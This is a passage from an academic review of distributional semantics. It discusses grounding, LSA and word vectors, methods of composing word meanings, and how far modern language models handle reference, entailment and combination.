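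Glenberg and Robertson reply that this assumes the problem is already solved. Someone has to know which photographs contain rabbits before filling in the cells, and recognising rabbits is a large part of what grounding is supposed to explain. In LSA, the new column would be equivalent to another passage containing the word *rabbit*, with no record of ears or fur. They also cite evidence that children can't learn a language just by watching television, even though it provides words and pictures together.

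Günther and colleagues answer that researchers use text mainly because it is plentiful and easy to divide into words. The distributional hypothesis doesn't limit a word's contexts to other words. They compare this with a theory by Rolf Zwaan and Carol Madden, from the opposing, embodied tradition, in which people remember traces of what they see, do and hear. Seeing a dog while hearing *dog* links two traces, much as reading *dog* near *leash* does. On this view, a distributional model could include perception and still work on the same principle.

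By 2019 several research teams had built such models. Mark Andrews, Gabriella Vigliocco and David Vinson (2009) combined a corpus with lists of features that people had written for words. Their statistical model learned from both at once, so a word's features could influence what it learned from the text. The combined model matched human data better than models trained on either source alone. But the features were written descriptions, so the model learned about perception from what people reported.

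Other teams used images directly. Elia Bruni and colleagues, who created the MEN benchmark, extracted visual features from labelled pictures and merged them with word vectors, which improved predictions of human similarity ratings. Later models added sounds and data about smells. Günther and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. The text and images usually came from separate collections, whereas a child often hears the word *rabbit* while looking at a rabbit. The models also learned by passive observation, whereas children act on things and talk to people.

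More recent models weaken the objection about knowing which pictures contain rabbits. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images with captions. Nobody gave it a list of objects or marked where the rabbits were, so it had to learn from the pixels what pictures captioned with *rabbit* have in common. People did write the captions, but children also depend on others to name things for them. A model like this links the word to how rabbits look, which LSA does not, though it can't physically interact with them.

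### What text reveals about how things look

Language describes the world, so patterns in text often match patterns in the world. The psychologist Max Louwerse calls his version of this idea the symbol interdependency hypothesis. When Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) applied multidimensional scaling to word vectors for city names, the resulting positions correlated with the cities' real locations. Writers tend to mention nearby cities in similar contexts, which is enough to recover a rough map. Günther and colleagues list related findings about which sense people use to perceive a thing, whether it is usually high up or low down, and which actions make sense with it.

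Louwerse and Nick Benesh also recovered a map of Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. This is impressive evidence about the information in text, but such evidence can't establish reference, because the method works even for places that don't exist. Even when the cities are real, a map made this way doesn't show which direction is north until someone aligns it with an ordinary map.

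People blind from birth provide a human comparison. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny tested what 20 of them knew about how animals look. The participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. They largely agreed with sighted people on everything except colour. If they had learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because sighted people found it the easiest property to put into words. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people infer much of what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

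Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied the same year that word vectors could account for much of this knowledge. Similarities computed from text were related to how people had sorted the animals, so blind people might learn about appearance from how words are used, even if nobody describes the animals to them. The two explanations are hard to separate because animals of the same kind have names that tend to occur in similar contexts.

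Blind people use *elephant* to refer to elephants, so a speaker doesn't have to see something to refer to it. But blind people can hear and touch things, and they talk with others about the objects around them. Their knowledge of how things look supports the claim that language conveys a great deal about appearance, but it gives much less support to the claim that a system with no senses could refer to anything.

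Davis and Yee (2021), in *Building semantic memory from embodied and distributional language experience*, review evidence that perception contributes to word meaning, even though people can learn much about appearance without sight. Some brain areas that people use to see fine differences in colour are also active when they think about an object's usual colour. Critics reply that this activity may be a by-product of understanding a word. But people with Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, also have difficulty with words and sentences about actions. This suggests that the motor system contributes to understanding them.

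Most such effects are small, and damage to motor areas doesn't stop a patient from identifying a hammer. Davis and Yee explain that knowledge of a hammer is spread over several senses and also comes from language, so most of it survives when one part is lost. On this account, a model without perception could match many human judgements even if perception is part of what people know about words.

### Asking language models about the senses

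Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this with about 4,442 words. They used existing ratings by more than 4,000 people on 18 scales. Seven scales measured properties not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or concrete a word is. Six measured how much people experience what a word refers to through each sense, including awareness of the inside of the body, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of body parts such as the legs and hands.

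The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned from text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images. They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with each other. Here is how often they found no evidence that it did:

| Scales | Model as close to people as another person |
|---|---|
| pleasantness, concreteness and others | 16 of 28 comparisons |
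| senses | 4 of 24 |
| movements | 2 of 20 |

All six successes on the senses and movements came from GPT-4. An earlier version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, gives correlations with average human ratings for two of the models:

| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| pleasantness | above .90 | above .90 |
| how easy it is to imagine | .26 | .91 |
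| vision | .27 | .76 |
| movements of the foot or leg | .38 | .58 |

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision in the human ratings. Across all 18 scales, the correlation between improvement and relatedness to vision was .77. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on images helped, but they note that OpenAI has published little about how else the two models differ. Some of the pattern may also be due to GPT-3.5 having less room to improve on some scales, since its ratings of pleasantness were already close to people's.

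Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome this approach because it helps separate what language contributes to concepts from what the senses contribute. That is difficult to do in people, who usually have both. But all four models are now several generations old, so their low scores don't establish a limit on what a model can learn from text.

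The scores may even underestimate what those models had learned. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a recent study in which further training on some of the human ratings considerably improved models' ratings of sensory and motor strength. The extra training data were numbers, so the models gained no sensory experience. They may have learned to use information they already had, or to imitate the raters more closely. Either way, a model can get better at predicting how strongly people associate *flower* with smell without being able to smell.

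Good ratings also don't guarantee humanlike answers to other questions. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) gave 21 current and open models two psychological experiments in which people list properties of abstract concepts. The models differed greatly and consistently from people in how they connected these concepts to experience. The paper also found features related to the senses, inner states and social life inside two models from Google's Gemma 3 family. The models may therefore represent this information without using it as people do when they describe a concept.

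Researchers can test models trained on images in ways they can't test text-only models. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* adapts to such models experiments on whether people picture what a sentence implies. Someone who reads about an egg in a frying pan, for example, responds faster to a picture of a broken egg than to one of a whole egg. The models were sensitive to the colours and shapes that sentences implied, but not to size or orientation, so training on images had connected their words to only some visible properties.

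### Can a system refer without perceiving?

None of these tests shows whether a model's words refer to anything. *Language writ large*, a 2025 dialogue with ChatGPT about grounding, argues that language models completely lack the sensorimotor capacity that connects people's words to things. It suggests that part of their apparent understanding comes from constraints in language itself, which become visible only in very large amounts of text.

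Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that words in language models might refer to things in the world. They drew on the view that what a word refers to depends partly on its history. People today can refer to Aristotle because a chain of speakers connects their use of the name to people who knew him. Language models learn from texts that belong to such chains, so their words might refer in the same way.

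This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that speakers must perceive whatever they refer to. But a historical connection can't be enough for reference, and the way a system uses its words must also matter. LSA's vector for *dog* also goes back to writers who knew dogs, and so does a spreadsheet of similarity ratings. If that were enough, the spreadsheet would refer to dogs as well as any speaker does.

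*Symbols and grounding in large language models* treats the role of grounding in human meaning as an open question and recommends looking for measurable differences between models with and without it. If there are none, there is little reason to say that grounding matters for the questions under study. This is sensible advice for psychologists who want to explain behaviour, but such comparisons can't settle what words refer to, because speakers who behave identically may refer to different things. In another of Putnam's examples, people on a distant planet use *water* exactly as English speakers do, but their rivers contain a different substance, so their word refers to that substance.

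Putnam describes a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches but can still refer to elms because she can rely on people who know the difference. She can ask a gardener to point one out, and change her mind if the gardener corrects her. LSA and HAL have no way to consult people or be corrected about which trees are elms, even if LSA places *elm* in exactly the right position among the names of trees.

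## Logical relations, combination and use

A speaker who can't identify elms without a gardener's help still knows that every elm is a tree, that not every tree is an elm, and that nothing is both an elm and a beech. LSA and HAL leave out most of this knowledge because they reduce the relation between two words to a single number, even though one might expect a model built from text to handle relations between words better than it handles reference.

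### Opposites and kinds

Soup, weather and water can all be hot or cold, so *hot* and *cold* occur in very similar contexts. A model that gives similar vectors to words that can replace each other will therefore tend to place opposites close together. In a way this is correct, because both words describe temperature and differ only in which end of the scale they pick out. But that difference is important when people act on what the words mean, such as when deciding whether a pan is safe to lift.

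The cosine also doesn't show how two words are related. Kintsch (2000), in *Metaphor comprehension*, gives LSA's cosines between *shark* and four other words: *fins* (.74), *dolphin* (.74), *diver* (.70) and *fish* (.69). Sharks have fins, look like dolphins, endanger divers and are fish. Kintsch, a psychologist who worked with Landauer on LSA, acknowledges that the model doesn't explain how people understand these differences.

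The relation between *shark* and *fish* also has a direction. "Ann saw a shark" entails "Ann saw a fish", meaning that whenever the first sentence is true, the second is too. The reverse doesn't hold, because Ann could have seen a salmon. Negation reverses the direction, so "Ann saw no fish" entails "Ann saw no sharks", but not the other way round. The cosine of *shark* and *fish* is the same in either order, so it can't indicate which inference is valid.

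Researchers have tried to find the direction of the relation between two words in their vectors, which contain more information than their cosine. Emerson (2020) reviews these attempts in *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*. One is based on the distributional inclusion hypothesis, which holds that a general word should occur in all the contexts of the more specific words it covers, so the contexts of *lion* should be a subset of those of *animal*. Laura Rimell pointed out in 2014 that *mane* often occurs near *lion* but seldom near *animal*. Writers choose a word as specific as the occasion requires, so anyone describing a mane will normally name the lion. Rimell proposed instead to remove one word's contexts from the other's and test whether the remaining contexts still belong together. They do when the contexts of *lion* are removed from those of *animal*, but not when the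 contexts of *animal* are removed from those of *lion*.

### Training vectors on the missing relations

Another approach is to adjust finished vectors using lists of synonyms and antonyms. In 2016 Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues did this with a method called counter-fitting, which moves synonyms together and antonyms apart while keeping each word's other neighbours roughly where they were. The nearest neighbours of *expensive* included *cheaper* and *inexpensive* before the change, but neither afterwards. Counter-fitting raised the SimLex-999 score of a set of GloVe vectors from .41 to .58, and that of a stronger set from .69 to .74.

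Ivan Vulić and Mrkšić later used the length of a vector, which the cosine ignores, to represent how general a word is. Their method gives *dog* and *animal* similar directions but makes *animal* longer. It then scores the claim that the first word is a kind of the second as

(1 − cosine) + (first length − second length) / (first length + second length),

where a lower score means a stronger claim. Suppose that *dog* is (3, 4) and *animal* is (6, 8), with lengths of 5 and 10 and a cosine of 1. "A dog is an animal" then scores −5/15, or −0.33, and "An animal is a dog" scores +0.33. On HyperLex, a benchmark of 2,616 pairs that people rated for how far one thing is a kind of the other, this method reached a correlation of about .69.

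Ivan Vendrov and colleagues instead trained vectors so that a more specific word has a larger number on every dimension. Using the hierarchy in WordNet, their vectors classified 90.6% of held-out pairs correctly. But simply chaining the links in the training data (a poodle is a dog and a dog is an animal, so a poodle is an animal) got 88.2%.

These results prove that vectors can represent opposites and categories. They are much weaker evidence that text supplies this information, because lexicographers had already recorded which words are opposites and which things are kinds of other things. Other programs try to learn categories from ordinary word vectors and a set of examples. Omer Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that these programs mostly learn that words like *animal* are typical category names, and hardly compare the two words in each pair.

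The geometry of the space can also make logical relations hard to represent. Emerson notes that WordNet lists *bass* as a kind of singer, voice, melody, pitch and instrument. If a model places *bass* close to all five, the triangle inequality forces the five to be close to one another, even though they are far apart in WordNet's hierarchy.

### Who bit whom

People also combine words, so a theory of word meaning has to provide meanings that can be combined. LSA represents a passage by the average of its word vectors. Lake and Murphy give the example of "The angry dog bit a sleeping snake" and "A sleeping dog bit the angry snake". Both sentences contain the same seven words, so LSA gives them the same vector. It also gives that vector to any other ordering of the words, such as "sleeping angry bit snake dog the a".

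Landauer knew about this problem, and in 1997 he published a similar pair of sentences about an office manager and a bottle. But he thought it less serious than it looks. In 2002 he estimated how much information word order could carry in a sentence of 20 words from a vocabulary of 100,000. Choosing the words takes 20 × log₂ 100,000, or 332 bits. Putting 20 different words in order takes at most log₂ 20!, or 61 bits. Word choice would therefore account for about 84% of the total.

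This helps explain why averages work so well for marking essays. But the calculation counts possible messages without measuring how much the differences between them matter, and in the example, the other 16% determines which animal got bitten.

Averaging word vectors is a problem even for two-word phrases. *Composition in Distributional Models of Semantics* (Mitchell and Lapata, 2010) repeats an objection that a brown cow is not halfway between brown and a cow. Adding *brown* should make the meaning of *cow* more specific, but an average lies between the two words and loses some of what is distinctive about each.

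### Kintsch's predication method

Kintsch wanted LSA to reflect that a horse runs in one way and a colour in another. His method, predication, uses the subject to select the relevant parts of what the sentence says about it. He published it in full in 2001, after applying it to metaphors such as "My lawyer is a shark" in the 2000 paper. It has four steps:

1. Find the 500 words closest to *shark*.
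2. From these, pick the five with the highest cosines with *lawyer*.
3. Drop any whose cosine with either word is below .14, which is two standard deviations above the average for LSA's vocabulary.
4. Average the remaining words with *lawyer* and *shark*.

The cosine of *lawyer* and *shark* is −.01, and their plain average stays close to *fish*. Predication moves the vector towards *viciousness* instead. Because the first step uses only the neighbours of *shark*, the method also gives a different result for "My shark is a lawyer". Here are the cosines for another reversible metaphor:

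| | *scalpel* | *axe* |
|---|---|---|
| *surgeon* | .29 | .05 |
| *butcher* | .01 | .37 |
| "My surgeon is a butcher" | .10 | .42 |
| "My butcher is a surgeon" | .25 | .26 |

In Kintsch's model, calling a surgeon a butcher moves the meaning of *surgeon* away from *scalpel* and towards *axe*, and calling a butcher a surgeon does the reverse. This was one of seven further metaphors he tested, comparing each with one word that suited its intended meaning and one that didn't. In the six that worked, the average cosine was .36 for the suitable word and .22 for the unsuitable one. Plain averaging hardly separated the two, with cosines of .32 and .30. Kintsch's method failed on "Her marriage is an icebox", probably because *icebox* was rare in the corpus and *marriage* had no link with *cold*.

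Predication needs a person or another program to identify the subject and predicate first. It therefore can't determine from the words alone whether the dog or the snake did the biting, though it could use that information if it were supplied. Kintsch acknowledges this requirement, and also that the method has no clear way to reject nonsense.

### Adding, multiplying and transforming

Kintsch illustrated his method with a few examples of his own choice. Mitchell and Lapata (2008), in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, compared it with simpler methods on the same footing. They explain the differences with invented counts for *horse* and *run*:

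| | *animal* | *stable* | *village* | *gallop* | *jockey* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *horse* | 0 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| *run* | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| added | 1 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 4 |
| multiplied | 0 | 48 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| added, with the neighbour *ride* | 3 | 29 | 13 | 23 | 5 |

Addition includes everything that either word occurs with. Multiplication emphasises what they share, so *stable* and *gallop* now score far higher than *village*. But a zero in either vector makes the product zero, so the link with *jockey* is lost because *run* never occurred near it in this example. The last row adds the vector for *ride* (2, 15, 7, 9, 1), a neighbour of *run* that suits horses, as Kintsch's method would.

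To test the methods, Mitchell and Lapata wrote sentences in which the subject changes the meaning of the verb. A fire that glowed is more like one that burned than one that beamed, while the reverse is true of a face. They used 15 verbs, each with four subjects and two comparison verbs, and 49 people rated the similarity of the resulting pairs from 1 to 7. These are the correlations with the ratings:

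| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| verb alone, ignoring the subject | .08 |
| addition | .04 |
| Kintsch's method | .09 |
| multiplication | .17 |
| multiplication and weighted addition together | .19 |
| one person with the others | .40 |

Addition did worse than ignoring the subject, and multiplication did about twice as well as Kintsch's method. But all the scores were low, and people didn't agree very closely with each other either. Mitchell's thesis, *Composition in distributional models of semantics*, extended the comparison to predicting words in text and to reading times, and found reasonably consistent results across the tasks. Multiplication doesn't solve the problem of the dog and the snake, though, because, like addition, it gives the same result in either order (3 × 4 equals 4 × 3).

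*Composing distributions* contrasts methods that mix vectors with methods that treat some words as functions acting on others. In 2010 Marco Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli took the second approach to adjectives. They represented each noun by a vector and each adjective by a matrix, a table of numbers that turns the noun's vector into a vector for the phrase. Suppose that vectors record how often a word occurs near *sky* and near *blood*, and that *red* follows these rules (the numbers are invented):

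- new *sky* entry = 1 × *sky* + 0 × *blood*
- new *blood* entry = 2 × *sky* + 1 × *blood*

*Red* moves *moon* from (10, 1) to (10, 21) but leaves *hair* at (0, 1). The adjective adds an association with blood to *moon* but not to *hair*. Adding a fixed vector for *red*, or multiplying by one, could not produce both results.

Baroni and Zamparelli learned each matrix from the corpus. They counted the contexts of phrases such as "bad luck" as if each phrase were one word, then found the matrix that best turned the noun vectors into the phrase vectors. To test it, they predicted vectors for held-back phrases and checked how highly each phrase's actual vector ranked among the prediction's neighbours. Among tens of thousands of candidates, the median rank was 170, compared with 257 for addition. In an example from Baroni's lecture slides, adding *red* to *moon* links the phrase about equally to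 *blood* (20.3) and *brown* (20.7), while applying the matrix for *red* links it much more strongly to *blood* (23.9) than to *brown* (7.1).

The same idea can distinguish the two sentences about the dog. A verb such as *bit* becomes a larger table with one slot for the subject and another for the object, so exchanging the two nouns changes the result. With 300 dimensions, an adjective needs 90,000 numbers, and a verb with two slots needs 27 million if sentence vectors also have 300 dimensions. Few verbs are common enough to estimate that many.

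A high score on phrase similarity can also be misleading. Lake and Murphy cite a 2020 study by Lang Yu and Allyson Ettinger, who found that models could do well on such tests without really combining the words, because similar phrases usually contain similar words. When they removed this clue, the models' scores fell sharply.

### Five tests for a theory of word meaning

Lake and Murphy think that researchers should judge a theory of word meaning by what it allows people to do with words. They propose five tests, and in 2020 tried out the neural networks of the time on several of them:

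| What word meanings must support | Example | Results around 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| describing a scene, or understanding a description | "That knife is in the wrong place." | a captioning program saw a suitcase on top of a car with an open bonnet |
| choosing words to suit a goal | "I am looking for a knife to cut the butter." | booking programs had goals but used stock phrases, while chat programs were fluent but had no clear goals |
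| following instructions | "Pick up the knife carefully." | a program trained to reach targets in other directions never reached one to the south-west |
| combining concepts in new ways | "That's a real apartment dog." | GPT-2 agreed with people about 7 of 15 phrases |
| changing beliefs | "Sharks are fish but dolphins are mammals." | BERT's completions treated squirrels as mammals, but "a squirrel" as a bird |

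A theory can pass without cameras or hands if its representations would work once someone attached them. LSA's vector for *knife* lies near the vectors for *blade* and *sharp*, but it doesn't indicate that the blade is the part that cuts, so a robot couldn't use it to choose the right end to hold.

The fourth test is harder than Baroni and Zamparelli's. Empty stores typically lose money, although neither stores nor empty things typically do. People work this out because they know that stores earn money by selling things and that an empty one has nobody to sell to. Murphy collected 15 such cases in 1988. GPT-2 got the empty stores example wrong, giving a higher probability to losing money after "Regular stores" than after "Empty stores". The relation between the two words also varies from phrase to phrase. An ocean wave is part of the ocean, whereas an ocean view is a view of it.

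In Lake and Murphy's account, a word points to a concept, and concepts are the building blocks of people's knowledge of the world. The concept of a knife connects what knives look like with what they are for, so hearing "knife" gives access to both. Perception and action connect the concept to actual knives. Words can also shape concepts. For example, a child may form a new concept when a parent says, "That's not a cow, it's a goat."

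This view explains more of what people do than LSA does, but much less precisely. LSA gives exact predictions for any pair of words in its vocabulary. Lake and Murphy concede that accounts based on background knowledge are hard to formalise, and they leave open where the meaning of *dog* ends and general knowledge about dogs begins. The idea that a word is a pointer to a concept remains incomplete as a theory until someone specifies what concepts contain and how they combine.

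### How much should word meaning explain?

Proponents of LSA disagree about how much of meaning it should explain. Kintsch calls it an incomplete model of meaning that psychologists need to combine with a model of comprehension. Landauer claimed more for it, and titled his opening chapter in Landauer, McNamara and colleagues' *Handbook of Latent Semantic Analysis* (2007) "LSA as a Theory of Meaning". Unlike most accounts of truth and reference, LSA offers a mechanism for how children learn so many words.

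In *LSA and Meaning*, from the same book, Kintsch, McNamara and colleagues (2007) argue that theories of comprehension and problem solving need a workable model of human knowledge at roughly its real scale. They also predict that LSA is only the beginning of "a widespread surge of models of human knowledge". Scale is a real advantage, since in Lake and Murphy's own examples of earlier models with explicit relations, researchers had to enter facts by hand, such as that a canary is yellow. But a theory that explains how people learn can still leave out part of what they learn.

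Westera and Boleda (2019), in *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*, defend word vectors by questioning what critics ask of them. They distinguish what an expression means outside any context from what a speaker means by it on a given occasion. Someone who says "The red cat is chasing a mouse" may be talking about an orange cat, a cat covered in red paint or, in the right setting, a red car driving behind a motorbike. Westera and Boleda argue that no definition covers all these uses, which have only the expression itself in common. They conclude that the expression's meaning should be a summary of all its uses, which is what a word vector is.

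They argue that "words don't refer, speakers do", and they say the same of truth and entailment. They note that the vector for *cat* summarises occurrences of the word, not of the animal. Although being a cat entails being an animal, an occurrence of the word *cat* cannot be an occurrence of the word *animal*. They therefore consider it a mistake to train vectors to represent category inclusion, as Vulić and Mrkšić did, even if the results are useful. They interpret Lewis's remark that semantics without truth conditions is not semantics as an intuition about what a typical speaker would mean.

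Westera and Boleda treat composition similarly. The usual argument that the meanings of expressions must combine is that people can understand sentences they have never encountered. But a listener might first work out what the speaker means by each word and then combine the results. Most of the combining would then belong to speaker meaning. They leave open how much of it does.

This defence of the strong distributional hypothesis is consistent, but it succeeds by having word meaning explain less. If a vector is only the starting point for interpretation, we still need to explain how a listener works out which cat is meant and concludes that it is an animal. Lake and Murphy use concepts to explain this. The two sides therefore agree about much of what vectors leave out, but disagree about whether it counts as word meaning.

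One substantive disagreement is about whether word meanings have a stable core from which entailments could follow. Westera and Boleda think they don't. A critic can answer that anyone who calls Rex a dog in the ordinary sense, on any occasion, is committed to his being an animal. Such a regular inference seems to belong to the word as much as to the speaker. Unusual uses, such as calling a sausage a dog, don't obviously undermine it, because listeners recognise them as different senses.

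Emerson quotes the linguist Alexander Koller's complaint that a field which only extends existing models to new tasks can't be proved wrong, because nobody has stated what would count as failure. Emerson's own goal is to describe the meanings of all utterances in a language, including how words relate to the world and to one another. He concludes that a word shouldn't be represented as a single point in space. If *dog* were a region instead, Rex would be a point inside it, and the region for *dog* could lie inside the region for *animal*. This would support the inference from *dog* to *animal* but not the reverse.

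Regions can also have blurred edges. In a 1973 study by William Labov, people named drawings of cups, mugs and bowls consistently when the shapes were typical, but not when a shape was too wide for a cup and too narrow for a bowl. Replacing the point with a probability distribution doesn't give the same result as using a region with blurred edges. The total probability must be 1, so a general word such as *animal* spreads it more thinly than *dog*. Rex would then seem a poorer example of an animal than of a dog, although he is fully both. Emerson had trained models that treat words as classifiers, which sort things by whether the word applies to them, but found them too slow to use all the text available.

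### What language models can now do

Large language models also learn from where words occur in text, but they use far more text than LSA and take account of word order. Their developers then train them on examples of good answers and on people's preferences, and many models also learn from images. They now do much of what the five tests require. They describe photographs, follow long instructions, explain phrases nobody has used before, and reason from facts a user has just told them.

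Mathematical proofs are a demanding test of entailment, since each step must follow from earlier ones and many steps involve negation. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Two years earlier, Nick McKenna and colleagues found that language models often accepted a conclusion because it had appeared in their training text, whether or not it followed from the premise.

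In 2024, Hayley Ross, Kathryn Davidson and Najoung Kim tested word combinations, many of them new to both people and models, with questions such as whether artificial intelligence is still intelligence. The largest models drew humanlike conclusions when the context settled the answer. When it didn't, people's answers varied, and no model matched the spread of those answers for more than 75% of the phrases.

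In 2020, Lake and Murphy found that image programs didn't recognise a leaf held over a frog as an umbrella. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2, which combined a model of language and images with control of a robot arm, chose a rock when asked for an improvised hammer. Both tasks require knowledge of what things can be used for.

When a language model learns a fact in one direction during training, it can't reliably use it in the other. A person who learns that Mary is Tom's mother normally also learns that Tom is her son. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about many celebrities and their parents. It named the parent correctly 79% of the time when given the celebrity, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name her son when given her name. When the fact appeared in the conversation, models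 could use it in both directions.

Negation remains difficult for models that compare single vectors. CLIP matches a picture with a caption by turning each into one vector and taking the cosine. In 2025 Kumail Alhamoud and colleagues tested CLIP and similar models on captions that mention what a picture doesn't contain, such as a beach without people, and found that the models often did no better than chance. Further training on captions with negation raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 28 percentage points, so the problem was at least partly the training, not only the use of a cosine.

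The successes of language models strongly support the weak distributional hypothesis. Harris included the positions of surrounding words in a word's distribution. LSA discards those positions, but a network that uses them can learn a great deal about entailment and combination. This learning goes well beyond Landauer and Dumais's conservative claim about vocabulary tests. It doesn't show that text alone is enough for everything language models do, because their training also uses images, worked examples and human preferences.

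Support for the strong hypothesis is more limited. Language models learn from trillions of words, far more than any child hears or reads. They also differ greatly from a table of word vectors. A transformer changes each word's vector by adding information from the other words in the sentence, much as Kintsch's method does with selected neighbours, but it learns what to add and repeats the process through many layers. Westera and Boleda can point out that the fixed vectors in the first layer are only the starting point for interpretation. Lake and Murphy can reply that the later layers may have learned something like the concepts they asked for.

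The evidence for these abilities comes from the systems' behaviour, and word-pair scores would not have revealed it. In 2020, BERT's nearest neighbours for *dog* were all animals, but it still completed "A squirrel is a" with *bird* rather than *mammal*.
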